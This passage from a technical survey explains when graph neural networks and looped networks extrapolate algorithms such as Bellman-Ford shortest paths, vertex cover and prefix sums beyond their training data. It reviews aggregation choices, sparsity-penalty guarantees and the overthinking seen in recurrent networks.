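In the second round, B's distance drops from 4 to 3 because the route through A has length 1 + 2. C's distance becomes 6, the smaller of 1 + 5 through A and 4 + 4 through B. A third round would not change any of the distances.

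The last column repeats the calculation with every weight multiplied by 100. A network trained only on weights from 1 to 5 would receive weights up to 500, but an addition that is correct for small numbers is also correct for large ones, and the minimum works at any scale.

The learned addition doesn't even have to be exact. Suppose the module returns $h_v + 1.01\,w + 0.05$. After two rounds, the distance to C comes out as 6.16 instead of 6, an error of 2.7%. With the larger weights it is 606.1 instead of 600, an error of 1.0%. The error in the slope stays at 1% of the distance, and the constant matters less as the distances grow. (An error in the coefficient of $h_v$ would be worse, since it compounds from round to round.)

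### Why a sum fails

A ReLU network can compute the minimum of two numbers exactly, however large they are, because $\min(a, b) = a - \max(0, a - b)$. The same is true for any fixed number of inputs. Most GNNs add up the messages from a node's neighbors, and if such a network fails on shortest paths, it is not because ReLU units cannot represent a minimum.

The difficulty is that no module ever receives the candidates side by side. The first module handles one neighbor at a time, the network adds the resulting messages, and the next module gets only the total. To find the minimum, the network would need a function $\phi$ before the sum and a function $\rho$ after it such that

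$$\rho\big(\phi(x_1) + \dots + \phi(x_n)\big) = \min(x_1, \dots, x_n)$$

for every number of neighbors $n$.

Inside the training range, a sum network can approximate the minimum. Xu, Li and colleagues point out that the logarithm of a sum of exponentials is close to a maximum, and reversing the signs gives a minimum. For candidates of 4, 4 and 3, the formula $-\tfrac{1}{5}\log(e^{-20} + e^{-20} + e^{-15})$ gives 2.997. ReLU modules can learn to approximate the exponential and the logarithm over a limited range. If the weights are 100 times larger, the messages would have to be $e^{-2000}$ and $e^{-1500}$, and a module that continues in a straight line will produce very different values.

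Changing $\phi$ and $\rho$ does not help if the number of neighbors can grow without limit. Suppose $n$ neighbors all give the same distance $x$. Their total, $n\,\phi(x)$, moves out along a ray as $n$ increases, while the correct answer remains $x$. A finite ReLU network has finitely many linear pieces, so beyond some point on the ray $\rho$ follows a single piece. To keep returning $x$, $\rho$ must be constant there, and its value is then the constant term of that piece. Since there are only finitely many such terms, $\rho$ can keep returning $x$ for only finitely many distances $x$.

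The argument no longer applies when the number of neighbors is limited. *Theory of Graph Neural Networks* (Jegelka, 2022) gives the corresponding result that sums can approximate every continuous function of a set, over a bounded range, if the messages have at least as many coordinates as the set can have members. Even then, the network would have to learn the right weights from small examples.

Summing is the usual default because it keeps track of how many neighbors there are. *How Powerful are Graph Neural Networks?* (2018) explains that a sum, unlike a maximum or an average, can distinguish two identical neighbors from three. A theoretical result also shows that sum networks can do whatever other GNNs can. But Rosenbluth, Toenshoff and Grohe, in *Some Might Say All You Need Is Sum*, observe that this result holds only up to a given graph size, and larger graphs may require a different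 network.

The right aggregation depends on the task, and a maximum is no safer as a general choice. *On the Limitations of Representing Functions on Sets* (2019) proves that if a network combines messages by taking the maximum in each of their $N$ coordinates, no later step can recover the sum of more than $N$ numbers.

### Maximum degree

The largest degree in a graph, where a node's degree is its number of neighbors, is a simple target for which Xu and colleagues could prove both positive and negative results about extrapolation. Their Corollary 1 states that GNNs that sum over neighbors and then over all nodes (the *readout*) do not extrapolate well on it. In the proof, they argue that a maximum is not a composition of piecewise linear functions, so the final module would have to learn a function that Theorem 1 rules out far from the data. This premise is false for a fixed number of nodes,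 by the identity above, and they do not state explicitly that the number of nodes must vary.

The explanation is simpler for a network with one round and identical node features. Every message is the same vector, so each node's total is proportional to its degree, and the sum over all nodes is proportional to the number of edges. The output can therefore depend only on that number. A path of four nodes and a star with three points both have three edges, so the network gives them the same output, although the largest degree is 2 in the path and 3 in the star.

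The number of edges may still allow a fair guess at the degree on graphs of similar size, but the guess gets worse on larger graphs. In a complete graph, where every node neighbors every other, 25 nodes give 300 edges and a degree of 24, and 75 nodes give 2,775 edges and a degree of 74. A module that fitted complete graphs of around 25 nodes and then continued in a straight line would predict a degree of about 125 for the 75-node graph.

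Theorem 3 covers a network that sums over neighbors, which counts them, and then takes the maximum over nodes. All nodes have the same feature. For a training graph $G_i$, let $g_i$ and $g'_i$ be the largest and smallest degree, and let $N_i^{\max}$ and $N_i^{\min}$ be the numbers of nodes that have them. If the vectors

$$\left(g_i,\; g'_i,\; g_i N_i^{\max},\; g'_i N_i^{\min}\right)$$

span four-dimensional space, a one-round network trained in the NTK regime learns the largest degree exactly, for every graph.

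The four numbers come from the kernel's features. The network multiplies each node's degree by a random weight $w$ before taking the maximum, which selects the largest degree if $w$ is positive and the smallest if $w$ is negative. For each sign, the kernel has one feature for the selected degree and another for the sum of the degrees of all nodes that share it. The trained network is therefore a weighted sum of the four numbers in the vector. The correct weights are 1, 0, 0 and 0, and when the training vectors span the space, no other weights fit the labels.

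Four very small graphs are enough. A path of three nodes gives $(2, 1, 2, 2)$, a path of four gives $(2, 1, 4, 2)$, a star with three leaves gives $(3, 1, 3, 3)$, and a triangle gives $(2, 2, 6, 6)$. These vectors are linearly independent, so in the theorem's setting, a network trained on these graphs would give the correct output on a graph with a million nodes. That setting is very simple, since the maximum is the only nonlinear operation in the proof's network.

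Xu and colleagues trained ordinary GNNs on 5,000 graphs of 20 to 30 nodes and tested them on graphs of 50 to 100 nodes. Networks with a maximum readout extrapolated far better than networks with a sum readout, and the gap was smaller inside the training range. The maximum readout also worked when every node carried three irrelevant random numbers, drawn from −5 to 5 in training and from −10 to 10 in the test.

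Networks extrapolated well after training on trees, complete graphs and varied random graphs, but had larger errors after training on cycles, ladders or graphs where every node has degree 4. Within each of those last three families, all graphs have the same maximum degree, so a network can fit the training data by always returning that number.

Training on complete graphs gives good results even though Theorem 3 doesn't cover them. Their largest and smallest degrees are always equal, so their vectors span only two dimensions, not the four the theorem requires. In the theorem's setting, a network trained only on complete graphs would return the midpoint between the largest and smallest degree. The good results suggest that the four-dimensional condition only roughly describes what ordinary networks need.

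### Shortest paths and gravity in practice

The shortest-path networks trained on 10,000 graphs of 20 to 40 nodes, with edge weights from 1 to 5. The test graphs had 50 to 70 nodes and, in the harder version, weights up to 10. Networks that used a minimum again extrapolated better than networks that used a sum. But in both training and testing, Xu and colleagues chose only pairs of nodes whose shortest path had at most three edges, and they gave the network exactly three rounds. The experiment therefore tests extrapolation to larger graphs and weights, but not to more steps.

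Error was lowest when the training graphs were moderately dense and rose when they were sparser or denser. Xu and colleagues suggest that very sparse and very dense graphs both lead to degenerate solutions. A likely reason is that a minimum passes the training signal only to the neighbor that gives the smallest value. Sparse graphs often have only one route, so the training data has few examples that require comparing routes. When the graph is dense, some route nearly always has a low total weight, so the module learns mostly from edges with small weights.

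The third task shows the other place to put a nonlinearity, in the input. The network had to predict the velocity of each of three stars at the next moment. For star $u$, with position $x_u$ and velocity $v_u$, the answer is approximately

$$v_u + dt \cdot C \sum_{v \ne u} \frac{m_v\,(x_v - x_u)}{\|x_u - x_v\|^3},$$

where $m_v$ is the mass of another star, $dt$ is the time step and $C$ is a constant. The sum over the other stars matches a GNN with sum aggregation, but each term in it is a strongly curved function of position. Given only masses, positions and velocities, the networks extrapolated poorly. Xu and colleagues then attached the whole fraction to the edge between each pair of stars as an input feature. The modules now only had to scale it, add it up and add the old velocity, and extrapolation improved.

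The tests went well beyond the training data. In one, all the masses were drawn from ranges twice as high as in training. In the other, the stars were 1 to 20 meters apart, after training on distances of at least 30 meters. Gravity is 900 times stronger at 1 meter than at 30, so the new feature could be hundreds of times larger than in training. As with the logarithms in the planet data, the inputs were still outside the training support, but the function the network had to extrapolate was now linear.

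*Automated discovery of finite volume schemes using Graph Neural Networks* (2025) proves a similar guarantee for simulating heat with a method that divides space into cells and updates each cell from its neighbors. If a one-layer GNN has an error below $\varepsilon$ on every training graph, its error on graphs of other sizes is at most $\varepsilon\,(4 + 4/\Delta t + \mathcal{N})$, where $\Delta t$ is the time step and $\mathcal{N}$ is the largest number of neighbors in training. With a time step of 0.1 and three neighbors, the bound is $47\varepsilon$. The proof uses very simple training graphs, such as one with heat in a single cell, to limit how far each weight can be from its correct value.

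The architecture can also supply the nonlinearity needed for multiplication. Since $xy = \exp(\log x + \log y)$ for positive numbers, a network with logarithms before the learned step and an exponential after it only has to learn addition. Xu and colleagues cite earlier arithmetic networks of this kind as examples of linear alignment. Unlike with shortest paths, the relative error caused by slightly wrong coefficients depends on the size of the product. If both learned coefficients are 1.01 instead of 1, the network returns $(xy)^{1.01}$, which is 2.3% too high when the product is 10 and 15% too high when it is a million.

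### What the designer must already know

In all of these examples, someone chose the right nonlinear step in advance, and that choice supplied most of the solution. The shortest-path network had all of Bellman-Ford built in except one addition, and the gravity network had all of Newton's law built in except a constant. If building in the nonlinearity requires knowing the algorithm, one could often write the algorithm as a program instead.

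In an extreme case, Xu, Li and colleagues built a network that decides whether any subset of a set of numbers adds up to zero by checking every subset. It reached 98% accuracy, far above the other networks, but the designers had supplied the exhaustive search, and 40 numbers already have about a trillion subsets to check.

Training adds more when the overall procedure is known but the local step is not. Another of their experiments used a shortest-path problem in which the network had to learn an unknown function for the cost of each move. GNNs reached 94% accuracy with four rounds and 95% with seven. However, this experiment tested the networks only within the training distribution, and linear alignment would also require the unknown cost function to be linear in the inputs.

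Xu and colleagues mention searching over many architectures as the alternative to expertise. Accuracy inside the training range is a weak way to score the candidates, because a sum network and a minimum network can both do well there. Cross-validation had the same weakness when used to choose features for the sine wave.

The networks that extrapolate best tend to have more structure built in. *From Shortcut Learning to Discrete Neural Insertion Sort* (2026) reports that Discrete Neural Algorithmic Reasoning achieves perfect results outside the training distribution on several graph algorithms. The method restricts each node to a set of discrete states and separates the updates of those states from the arithmetic.

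The main reply is that a network can also learn useful features from unlabeled data. Xu and colleagues write the target as $f = g \circ h$, where $h$ turns the input into features and $g$ is a simple function of them. The network then needs labeled examples only to learn $g$. Unlabeled inputs from outside the labeled range can help it learn $h$, and these are often easy to get, since people can collect hard problems they cannot solve. The learned features might make the target linear, or they might place a hard problem close to easy ones, putting it within the training range. Xu and colleagues suggest this might explain why pretrained language models such as BERT perform better on unfamiliar data, but they did not test it.

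Unlabeled problems do not contain answers, so they cannot show which function of the features is the right one outside the labeled range. "The correct answer" and "the answer a competent labeler would give" could both be simple functions of the same good features. The features also have to be the right ones for the algorithm in question, which is a strong assumption when stated exactly. *Towards Distillation Guarantees under Algorithmic Alignment for Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) does so for a class of graph algorithms. It requires that, for each algorithm step $z$ in a given set, there is a weight vector $w$ of limited length such that

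$$\langle w, \varphi(x) \rangle = \mathcal{A}^l[z](x) \quad \text{for all inputs } x,$$

where $\varphi(x)$ is the trained network's internal representation of the input and $\mathcal{A}^l[z](x)$ is the result of repeating the step. A linear function of the features must therefore give the exact result on every input, including those nobody has labeled. Even this definition covers only graphs with one fixed number of nodes, so features that satisfy it need not work on larger graphs.

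## When training provably recovers the whole algorithm

An aligned network can carry out an algorithm with some setting of its parameters, but training may find different parameters that fit the same examples. *Graph neural networks extrapolate out-of-distribution for shortest paths* (Nerem, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives conditions that rule this out for Bellman-Ford. If the training loss is low enough on a particular small set of graphs, the network must compute shortest paths almost correctly on graphs of any size.

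### Five parameters and eight paths

Their simplest network performs one Bellman-Ford update and has five parameters, $p$, $q$, $b$, $c$ and $d$. With $\sigma$ standing for the ReLU function, it computes

$$h_v = \sigma\Big(c \min_{u \in \mathcal{N}(v)} \sigma\big(p\,x_u + q\,w(u,v) + b\big) + d\Big),$$

where $x_u$ is the current distance of node $u$ from the source, and a large number $\beta$ stands for infinity. Every node again counts as its own neighbor. The network is correct on every graph if $cp = cq = 1$ and $cb + d = 0$, apart from a condition on signs.

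Eight tiny graphs force these values. Four of them have a single edge, of length $a = 2$, 4, 6 or 8, and the far node should receive the distance $a$. The minimum has two candidates, $\sigma(qa + b)$ from the source and $\sigma(p\beta + b)$ from the far node's own old value. The second is the same in all four graphs, so it can give the right answer in at most one of them. In at most one of the other three can the inner ReLU output zero, because the network's output would then not depend on $a$ either. At least two graphs therefore satisfy

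$$a = cq\,a + (cb + d).$$

If they are the graphs with $a = 2$ and $a = 4$, subtracting one equation from the other gives $2 = 2cq$, so $cq = 1$ and $cb + d = 0$. Any other two lengths give the same result.

The other four graphs are two-edge paths with edge lengths $a$ and 0, where $a$ is 10, 12, 14 or 16. They start one step into the algorithm, so the middle node already has the distance $a$ and the last node should receive it unchanged. The same argument gives $a = cp\,a + (cb + d)$, so $cp = 1$.

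Two wrong solutions remain. If $c$, $p$ and $q$ were all negative, the minimum would always select the candidate with $\beta$, so the output would be the same for every $a$. Setting $p = q = c = d = 1$ and $b = -1$ satisfies all the equations but returns 1 for any distance below 1. This fails at the source node, whose distance must stay at 0.

Theorem 2.2 of Nerem and colleagues extends the argument to approximate fits. If the network's output is within $\epsilon/20$ of the right answer at every node of the eight graphs, for some $\epsilon$ below 1, then its output for a true distance $x$ on any graph lies between $(1-\epsilon)x - \epsilon$ and $(1+\epsilon)x + \epsilon$. For example, if the training errors are below 0.005, the output for a distance of 50 is between 44.9 and 55.1. Eight graphs are enough because the network can only switch between a few linear functions, each with very few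 coefficients.

### Counting nonzero parameters

A larger network has many more ways to fit a few small graphs. Nerem and colleagues therefore add an *L0 penalty*, a constant $\eta$ times the number of nonzero parameters, to the mean absolute error. Their main theorem covers networks with $L$ rounds of min aggregation, trained to reproduce $K \le L$ steps of Bellman-Ford. Each round applies an $m$-layer feedforward network to every neighbor, takes the minimum, and applies a second $m$-layer network to the result.

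Let $S = mL + mK + K$, and let $M$ be the total number of reachable nodes in the training graphs. Theorem 2.3 assumes that

$$0 < \epsilon < \eta < \frac{1}{2MS}$$

and that the training set includes certain small graphs. If the penalized loss is within $\epsilon$ of its global minimum, then at every node of every graph the output $h$ satisfies

$$(1 - M\epsilon)\,x \;\le\; h \;\le\; (1 + M\epsilon)\,x,$$

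where $x$ is the length of the shortest route with at most $K$ edges. (The proof in the appendix arrives at $2M\epsilon$, because it allows each of two training errors to be as large as $M\epsilon$. All the training errors together add up to at most $M\epsilon$, so the stated bound does follow.) The conditions on $\epsilon$ and $\eta$ also keep $M\epsilon$ below $1/(2S)$.

$S$ is the number of nonzero parameters Bellman-Ford needs in this architecture. In each of the $L$ rounds, the network after the minimum only passes one number through its $m$ layers, which takes $m$ nonzero weights. In $K$ of the rounds, the network before the minimum adds a distance and an edge length, which takes two weights in its first layer and one in each later layer. The biases are all zero. For two steps, two rounds and two-layer networks, $S$ is 10, out of tens of thousands of parameters if each layer has 64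 units.

Two training graphs show that fewer parameters cannot work:

- A single edge of length 1. If the network after the minimum is constant in any round, both nodes hold the same value from then on, because the graph is symmetric. The right answers are 0 and 1, so all $L$ of these networks need at least one nonzero weight in every layer.
- A ladder with two rows of $K + 1$ nodes. Steps along a row are free, steps that cross to the other row cost 1, and the source is at the start of one row. The far ends of the rows are at distances 0 and 1, but both have the same edge lengths around them. Only rounds that use both the neighbors' values and the edge lengths can carry the difference forward, and it takes $K$ of them to reach the far end.

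The limit on $\eta$ ensures that dropping a necessary parameter always increases the loss. Giving the same output to two nodes whose distances differ by 1 adds at least $1/M$ to the loss, whereas all $S$ parameters together add less than $1/(2M)$. An unnecessary parameter adds $\eta$, which is more than the allowed gap $\epsilon$. Any network whose loss is within $\epsilon$ of the minimum therefore has exactly $S$ nonzero parameters, in the places where Bellman-Ford needs them.

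With so few parameters left, each step reduces to

$$h_v^{(k)} = \mu_k \min_{u \in \mathcal{N}(v)} \left( h_u^{(k-1)} + \nu_k\, w(u,v) \right),$$

and only the numbers $\mu_k$ and $\nu_k$ remain to be determined. The rest of the training set does this, using paths of $K + 1$ edges that start one step in and have at most two edges of nonzero length. For $K = 2$, a path with edge lengths $a$, $b_1$ and $b_2$ gives the output

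$$\mu_1\mu_2\,a + \nu_1\mu_1\mu_2\,b_1 + \nu_2\mu_2\,b_2,$$

provided that the minimum follows the path. The correct answer is $a + b_1 + b_2$, so all three coefficients must be close to 1. The first step may still double every distance if the second halves it. Because the training paths constrain the products directly, the errors of individual steps don't compound. The minimum could fail to follow the path for up to $K$ values of $a$, so the training set includes $2K + 1$ values.

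### Gradient descent with a different penalty

The theorem applies to any network with a low enough loss, however it was found, but gradient descent can't minimize the L0 penalty directly. The number of nonzero parameters doesn't change when a nonzero weight shrinks slightly, so the penalty gives no direction to move in. In their experiments, Nerem and colleagues instead minimized squared error plus an L1 penalty, which is the sum of the parameters' absolute values.

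The clearest comparison used a one-round network and one step of Bellman-Ford. The training error was 0.002 both with and without the penalty. On 200 test graphs, which included cycles, complete graphs of up to 200 nodes and dense random graphs, the average relative error was 0.008% with the penalty and 21.2% without it. For a two-round network and two steps, the errors were 0.6% and 28.8%. The penalized networks' parameters also approached the sparse Bellman-Ford solution, and their L0-penalized loss came within the range that the theorem requires.

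The two-step networks were also tested on sparse random graphs averaging five neighbors per node. Feeding each network's output back in twice gave six steps in total.

| Nodes | Two steps, no penalty | Two steps, L1 penalty | Six steps, no penalty | Six steps, L1 penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.0% | 0.4% | 6.2% | 0.2% |
| 500 | 2.4% | 0.4% | 8.8% | 0.3% |
| 1,000 | 1.8% | 0.4% | 9.5% | 0.4% |

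For two steps, the error without the penalty was about five times as large, but it did not grow with the size of the graph either, so min aggregation alone was apparently enough to prevent that growth. The penalty mattered more on the first test set, which had denser graphs, and when the network was applied repeatedly. It mattered less in a narrower network that passed only one number per node between rounds, perhaps because such a network can represent fewer wrong solutions. The two-step errors for that network were about 1.8% with the penalty and 3.0% without.

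These experiments cover at most two learned steps. Nerem, Chen and colleagues (2026) published a later version under the same title at the Conference on Learning Theory, in which they describe sparsity as a tool for analyzing alignment. Their main result is again conditional. If a trained network minimizes the penalized loss, it implements $K$ steps of Bellman-Ford.

### What the guarantee needs

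The required training graphs are small, but Nerem and colleagues designed them around Bellman-Ford, and some start from the algorithm's state after one step. Someone who didn't know the algorithm could still label many small graphs by hand and hope to include the right ones. The theorem allows extra graphs, although they increase $M$ and so require a loss closer to the minimum. Supplying the intermediate states would be harder, since that requires knowing what the algorithm keeps track of.

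Wittig and Vasileiou reduce the training set to $K + 1$ paths and replace the L0 penalty with a weighted L1 penalty that gradient descent can use. If the loss is within $\epsilon$ of its minimum, the error is then at most $\epsilon(x + 1)$. This result requires the network to have exactly $K$ rounds and pass a single number through each minimum operation. The strength of the penalty and the edge lengths in the training set also grow exponentially with $K$. In their experiments, the test error stayed at about 0.003 from 64 to 1,024 nodes, compared with 0.005 to 0.006 for an ordinary L1 penalty.

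They also prove a more general result for networks that aggregate with a minimum, a maximum or an average. Suppose that, under some measure of distance, every possible graph, however large, is within $r$ of a graph in a finite training set. If neither the target nor the network can change by more than $B$ per unit of distance, the error on any graph is at most the largest training error plus $2Br$. The result covers a fixed number of steps of many algorithms, including one that solves the knapsack problem with a limited number of items. It does not cover counting a node's neighbors, because that number has no upper limit, so no finite set of graphs comes close to all the others. The theorem shows that a suitable training set exists but in general gives no practical way to find one. It also assumes that the input features come from a bounded range, so it applies to larger graphs but not to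 edge lengths beyond that range.

The theorem assumes from the start that the aggregation is a minimum. Someone who didn't know the algorithm would have to search over aggregations, and no theorem here guarantees that the one with the lowest penalized loss is right.

**A loss near the global minimum.** Nerem and colleagues can check that the loss is near its global minimum, $\eta S$, because they can calculate that minimum from the number of parameters Bellman-Ford needs. For an unknown algorithm, they could not tell whether a sparser solution existed, so a low loss would not show that training had recovered the algorithm. Neither group proves that gradient descent gets close enough to the minimum.

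In *Learning to Execute Graph Algorithms Exactly with Graph Neural Networks* (2026), Fetrat Qharabagh and three coauthors close this last gap in a different way. They train small networks directly on an algorithm's local instructions, use NTK theory to show that the training succeeds, and then run the trained networks at every node of a graph. The method covers Bellman-Ford, breadth-first search and depth-first search, but someone has to write down the instructions first.

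**The penalty helps only if the correct rule needs fewer parameters than the other rules that fit the training data.** This is plausible for addition, where a rule that returns zero for numbers longer than three digits needs extra parameters to detect the length. It is much less clear that "the correct answer" takes fewer parameters than "the answer a competent labeler would give". An unknown algorithm might well be sparse in a suitable architecture, but fitting the training data cannot confirm that it is.

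**The number of steps is fixed.** The network can take a graph of any size, but it only finds routes of up to $K$ edges. Finding longer routes requires running the network repeatedly, as in the six-step test. Similarly, Tong, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization in LLM Problem Solving*, found that language models trained on shortest paths transferred to new maps but failed on longer routes.

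### Approximation algorithms for harder problems

Shortest paths are easy to compute, so a learned solver for them has limited use. *Primal-Dual Neural Algorithmic Reasoning* (He and Vitercik, 2025) applies alignment to problems with no known fast exact algorithm. One is minimum vertex cover, where every node has a weight and the task is to choose the lightest set of nodes that touches every edge.

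A classical *primal-dual* algorithm solves it approximately by giving each edge a price, which starts at zero. It repeats three steps:

1. Divide each node's remaining weight by its number of remaining edges.
2. Raise each edge's price by the smaller of the two results at its ends, and subtract the increase from the remaining weight of both nodes.
3. Move every node with no remaining weight into the cover, and delete its edges.

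On a path A–B–C with node weights 2, 3 and 2, the prices of both edges rise by 1.5, which uses up B's weight, so B alone is the cover. In general, the cover weighs at most twice the optimum. Each chosen node's weight equals the total price of its edges, and each edge has only two ends, so the cover weighs at most twice the sum of all prices. No cover can weigh less than that sum, because the prices around a node never exceed its weight.

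He and Vitercik's network matches these steps by using a minimum to set the price increases and a sum to subtract them. Taking logarithms of the inputs turns the division into a subtraction. He and Vitercik prove that, with some parameters, the network reproduces the algorithm exactly and so has the same approximation guarantee. Neither this proof nor alignment guarantees that training finds those parameters.

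They trained the network on 1,000 graphs of 16 nodes, using both the algorithm's intermediate states and optimal solutions from an exact solver, which is fast only on small problems. On graphs of 1,024 nodes, the network's covers weighed 4.3% less than the algorithm's. When it was trained without the optimal solutions, its covers weighed 0.6% less than the algorithm's, and without the intermediate states, 9.5% more. Most of the generalization to larger graphs therefore came from imitating the algorithm, and the optimal solutions to small problems improved the results further. On minimum hitting set, a more general problem, however, the network beat the algorithm on graphs of up to 512 nodes but was 2.7% worse at 1,024.

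A network that improves on the algorithm no longer has the parameters for which He and Vitercik proved the guarantee. For vertex cover, running both the network and the classical algorithm and keeping the lighter valid cover restores the factor of two. This is simple because it only requires checking that each cover is valid and adding up its weight.

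## Repeating a learned step for longer than in training

The shortest-path networks carry out a fixed number of steps, so finding a longer route means running them again on their own output. The same approach may work for other problems if harder instances only require repeating the same step more times. A network that learned the step from small problems could then solve large ones by running longer, without further training.

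Many algorithms satisfy this assumption. A simple one computes *prefix sums* modulo 2. At each position in a string of bits, it outputs 1 if the number of ones so far is odd and 0 if even. The input 1, 0, 0, 1 gives 1, 1, 1, 0. A longer string takes more steps, but every step combines the previous output with the next bit in the same way.

### One block, more iterations

A feedforward network has different weights in each layer, so nobody can make it deeper after training. A *recurrent* or *looped* network applies one block of layers repeatedly. If $p$ encodes the input, $r$ is the shared block and $h$ turns the final state into an answer, the output after $m$ iterations is

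$$f(x; m) = h\big(r^m(p(x))\big),$$

and $m$ can be larger in testing than in training.

Schwarzschild, Borgnia and colleagues (2021), in *Can You Learn an Algorithm?*, trained such networks on 32-bit prefix sums and tested them on strings of 40 and 44 bits. At the same depth, recurrent networks solved 25% to 35% of the 40-bit strings and feedforward networks 22% to 25%. With extra iterations, the recurrent networks solved over 90% of the longer strings. Feedforward networks with up to 528 layers solved at most 53% of the 40-bit strings and 27% of the 44-bit strings. On mazes, recurrent networks trained on a 9×9 grid with 20 iterations solved about half of the 13×13 mazes, and more than 70% with five more iterations.

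The third task was to find the best move in chess puzzles. The networks trained on 600,000 easier puzzles and were tested on harder ones, and extra iterations helped only a little. The assumption that harder problems need more steps of the same kind is also less plausible here, because the difficulty ratings came from how human players did, and a puzzle can be hard for people for other reasons. Schwarzschild and colleagues warn that the ratings may be a poor measure of the computation required.

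### Decline with too many iterations

These test problems were only slightly larger than the training problems. When Bansal, Emam and colleagues (2022), in *End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks*, ran the same kind of network for much longer, its answers eventually got worse, even on problems it had already solved. They called this *overthinking* and proposed two remedies:

- **Recall.** The block receives the original input again at every iteration, along with its own previous output, so it cannot lose track of the problem.
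- **Progressive loss.** The network runs for a random number of iterations, and training then treats the result as a new starting point from which it must reach the answer in a random number of further iterations. This discourages behavior specific to, say, the fifth iteration, and teaches the block to improve on flawed partial solutions.

With both remedies, networks trained on 32 bits and at most 30 iterations solved 97% of 512-bit strings after about 200 iterations. The earlier networks solved none. Networks trained on 9×9 mazes solved 97% of 59×59 mazes with both remedies, 83% with recall alone, and none without recall. They also solved 74 of 100 mazes of size 201×201, and 20 of the 26 failures had a single wrong pixel. In chess, the remedies added only about 4% to accuracy but prevented a decline that otherwise began after about 70 iterations.

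Bansal and colleagues also ran a network on one maze for 50 iterations and then replaced its internal state with one from a different maze. A network with recall returned to the solution of the first maze. Its state apparently converged to a *fixed point*, a state that the block leaves unchanged, and the input determined which one.

A one-number example shows why recall matters. The rule $x_{t+1} = x_t/2$ converges to 0 from any start, so the input $x_0$ doesn't affect the limit. With recall, the rule $x_{t+1} = x_t/2 + x_0$ converges to $2x_0$. A network without recall can have more than one fixed point, but *Stability and Generalization in Looped Transformers* (Labovich, 2026) proves under mild conditions that, for almost all weights, the fixed points form a countable set that doesn't depend on the input. The input can then only determine which of these points the network approaches. In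 Labovich's experiments, looped transformers without recall solved no 512-bit prefix sums after training on 32 bits.

Normalizing the block's output at every iteration also helped, by making it easier for training to find fixed points that attract nearby states. The best normalized networks beat the best unnormalized ones by 13 percentage points on sudoku and 4.5 on chess. An attracting fixed point makes extra iterations harmless, but it can still be the wrong answer. Labovich describes the conditions as necessary but not sufficient.

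### Looped transformers

Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, applied the idea to Huginn, a 3.5-billion-parameter language model trained on 800 billion tokens. Its scores on reasoning benchmarks improved with more iterations, up to computation equivalent to that of a 50-billion-parameter model. According to Labovich, however, the gains level off beyond the number of loops used in training. The benchmark gains therefore show that looping is useful, but they are weak evidence that it extrapolates. Looping also increases computation and memory use. As *LoopCoder-v2* (2026) points out, every extra loop is another full pass through the block, and standard implementations store separate intermediate results for each loop.

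Smaller experiments test extrapolation more directly. In *Loop, Think, & Generalize*, Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026) trained looped transformers to follow chains of invented facts. Finding the spouse of a song's performer, for example, would take two hops. After training on chains of up to 12 hops, a model trained with six iterations reached 14 hops when it ran for more iterations, and one trained with eight reached 19. Running for too many iterations still lowered the models' confidence in the correct answer, and recall did not prevent this.

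One difficulty is that a network can solve the training problems without learning a step that repeats well. On a similar task, *Inside the Loop* (2026) found that in most training runs, looped models trained without supervision on the intermediate steps took about one hop per iteration if they had enough iterations, and several if they didn't. Accuracy inside the training range is again a poor guide to how many loops are enough. In *Beyond What Seems Necessary* (2026), that accuracy leveled off at around two loops, while accuracy outside the training distribution kept rising until about 36.

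For one simplified transformer, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Extrapolate in Depth with Looped Transformers*, could calculate when extra loops help and when they hurt. The task is to decide which nodes of a graph are connected by some path. After $t$ loops, the state is

$$H_t = E + \gamma^{(3^t-1)/2}\left(P^{3^t} - E\right).$$

Here $P$ spreads information from each node to its neighbors, and each loop triples the total number of spreading steps. $E$ is a matrix of equal entries, in which every pair of nodes looks connected. Training determines the single number $\gamma$. It sets $\gamma$ slightly below 1 to reduce the error that remains because information has not quite finished spreading after the training loops. If $\gamma$ were exactly 1, extra loops could only help.

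This small bias compounds with each loop. With $\gamma = 0.999$, the factor in front of the graph's structure is 0.99 after three loops, 0.69 after six and 0.04 after eight, when the state is close to $E$. The model therefore misses real connections if it runs too few loops and creates false ones if it runs too many. A model trained with three loops on four-node paths solved 16-node paths with six loops, but failed with too few or too many. Training with more loops brings $\gamma$ closer to 1 and widens the range of loop counts that work, but can make training much slower. Yang and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions on the training graphs, one can choose a suitable number of test loops from the training problem alone, without tuning on labeled hard problems. The proof assumes linear attention and unlimited training data.

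Another remedy is to change how each iteration updates the state. Li, Muhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling to Tens of Thousands of Test-Time Iterations with Loop-Native Attention Residuals*, studied a small looped transformer called TRM on very hard sudokus. Its accuracy peaked at 62.2% after 468 layers of computation and fell to 58.1% after 1,872, because later iterations overwrote correct solutions. Their own model, InfiLoop, moves only part of the way toward each new proposal $z_t$:

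$$h_t = h_{t-1} + g_t\,(z_t - h_{t-1}),$$

where the model computes the step size $g_t$, between 0 and 1, from the proposals themselves. The step size averaged about 0.40 during the search and jumped to 0.91 at the update that solved the puzzle. On a set of puzzles that both models had solved, TRM lost 19.7% of its solutions over the next 36 updates and InfiLoop lost none. InfiLoop's accuracy kept rising, to 92.7% at 24,960 layers, about 50 times the depth used in training. The training and test puzzles came from the same benchmark, so this result shows that a network can tolerate very long runs, not that it can solve harder puzzles than it trained on.

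### Internal states outside the training range

A repeated block takes its own earlier outputs as inputs. When it runs for longer than in training, these inputs can drift outside the training range, even if the original problem resembles those used in training. *Understanding and Improving Length Generalization in Recurrent Models* (Buitrago Ruiz and Gu, 2025) calls this the *unexplored states hypothesis*. The paper studies language models such as Mamba-2, which read one token at a time and compress everything so far into a fixed-size state. Each training sequence starts from an empty state and ends after about 2,000 tokens. On longer texts, some models' predictions became much worse.

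To test the hypothesis, they briefly trained the models further from other starting states. Random noise helped the 370-million-parameter model slightly but didn't fix the larger ones. Starting from the state the model had reached at the end of an unrelated text worked for every size. With about 0.1% of the original training budget, models trained on texts of 2,000 tokens could handle texts of 128,000. The starting states had to resemble those that arise on long texts, but the training texts could stay short. However, predicting the next word is not obviously harder at token 100,000 than at token 1,000, so this is evidence that the models can run for longer, not that they can solve harder problems.

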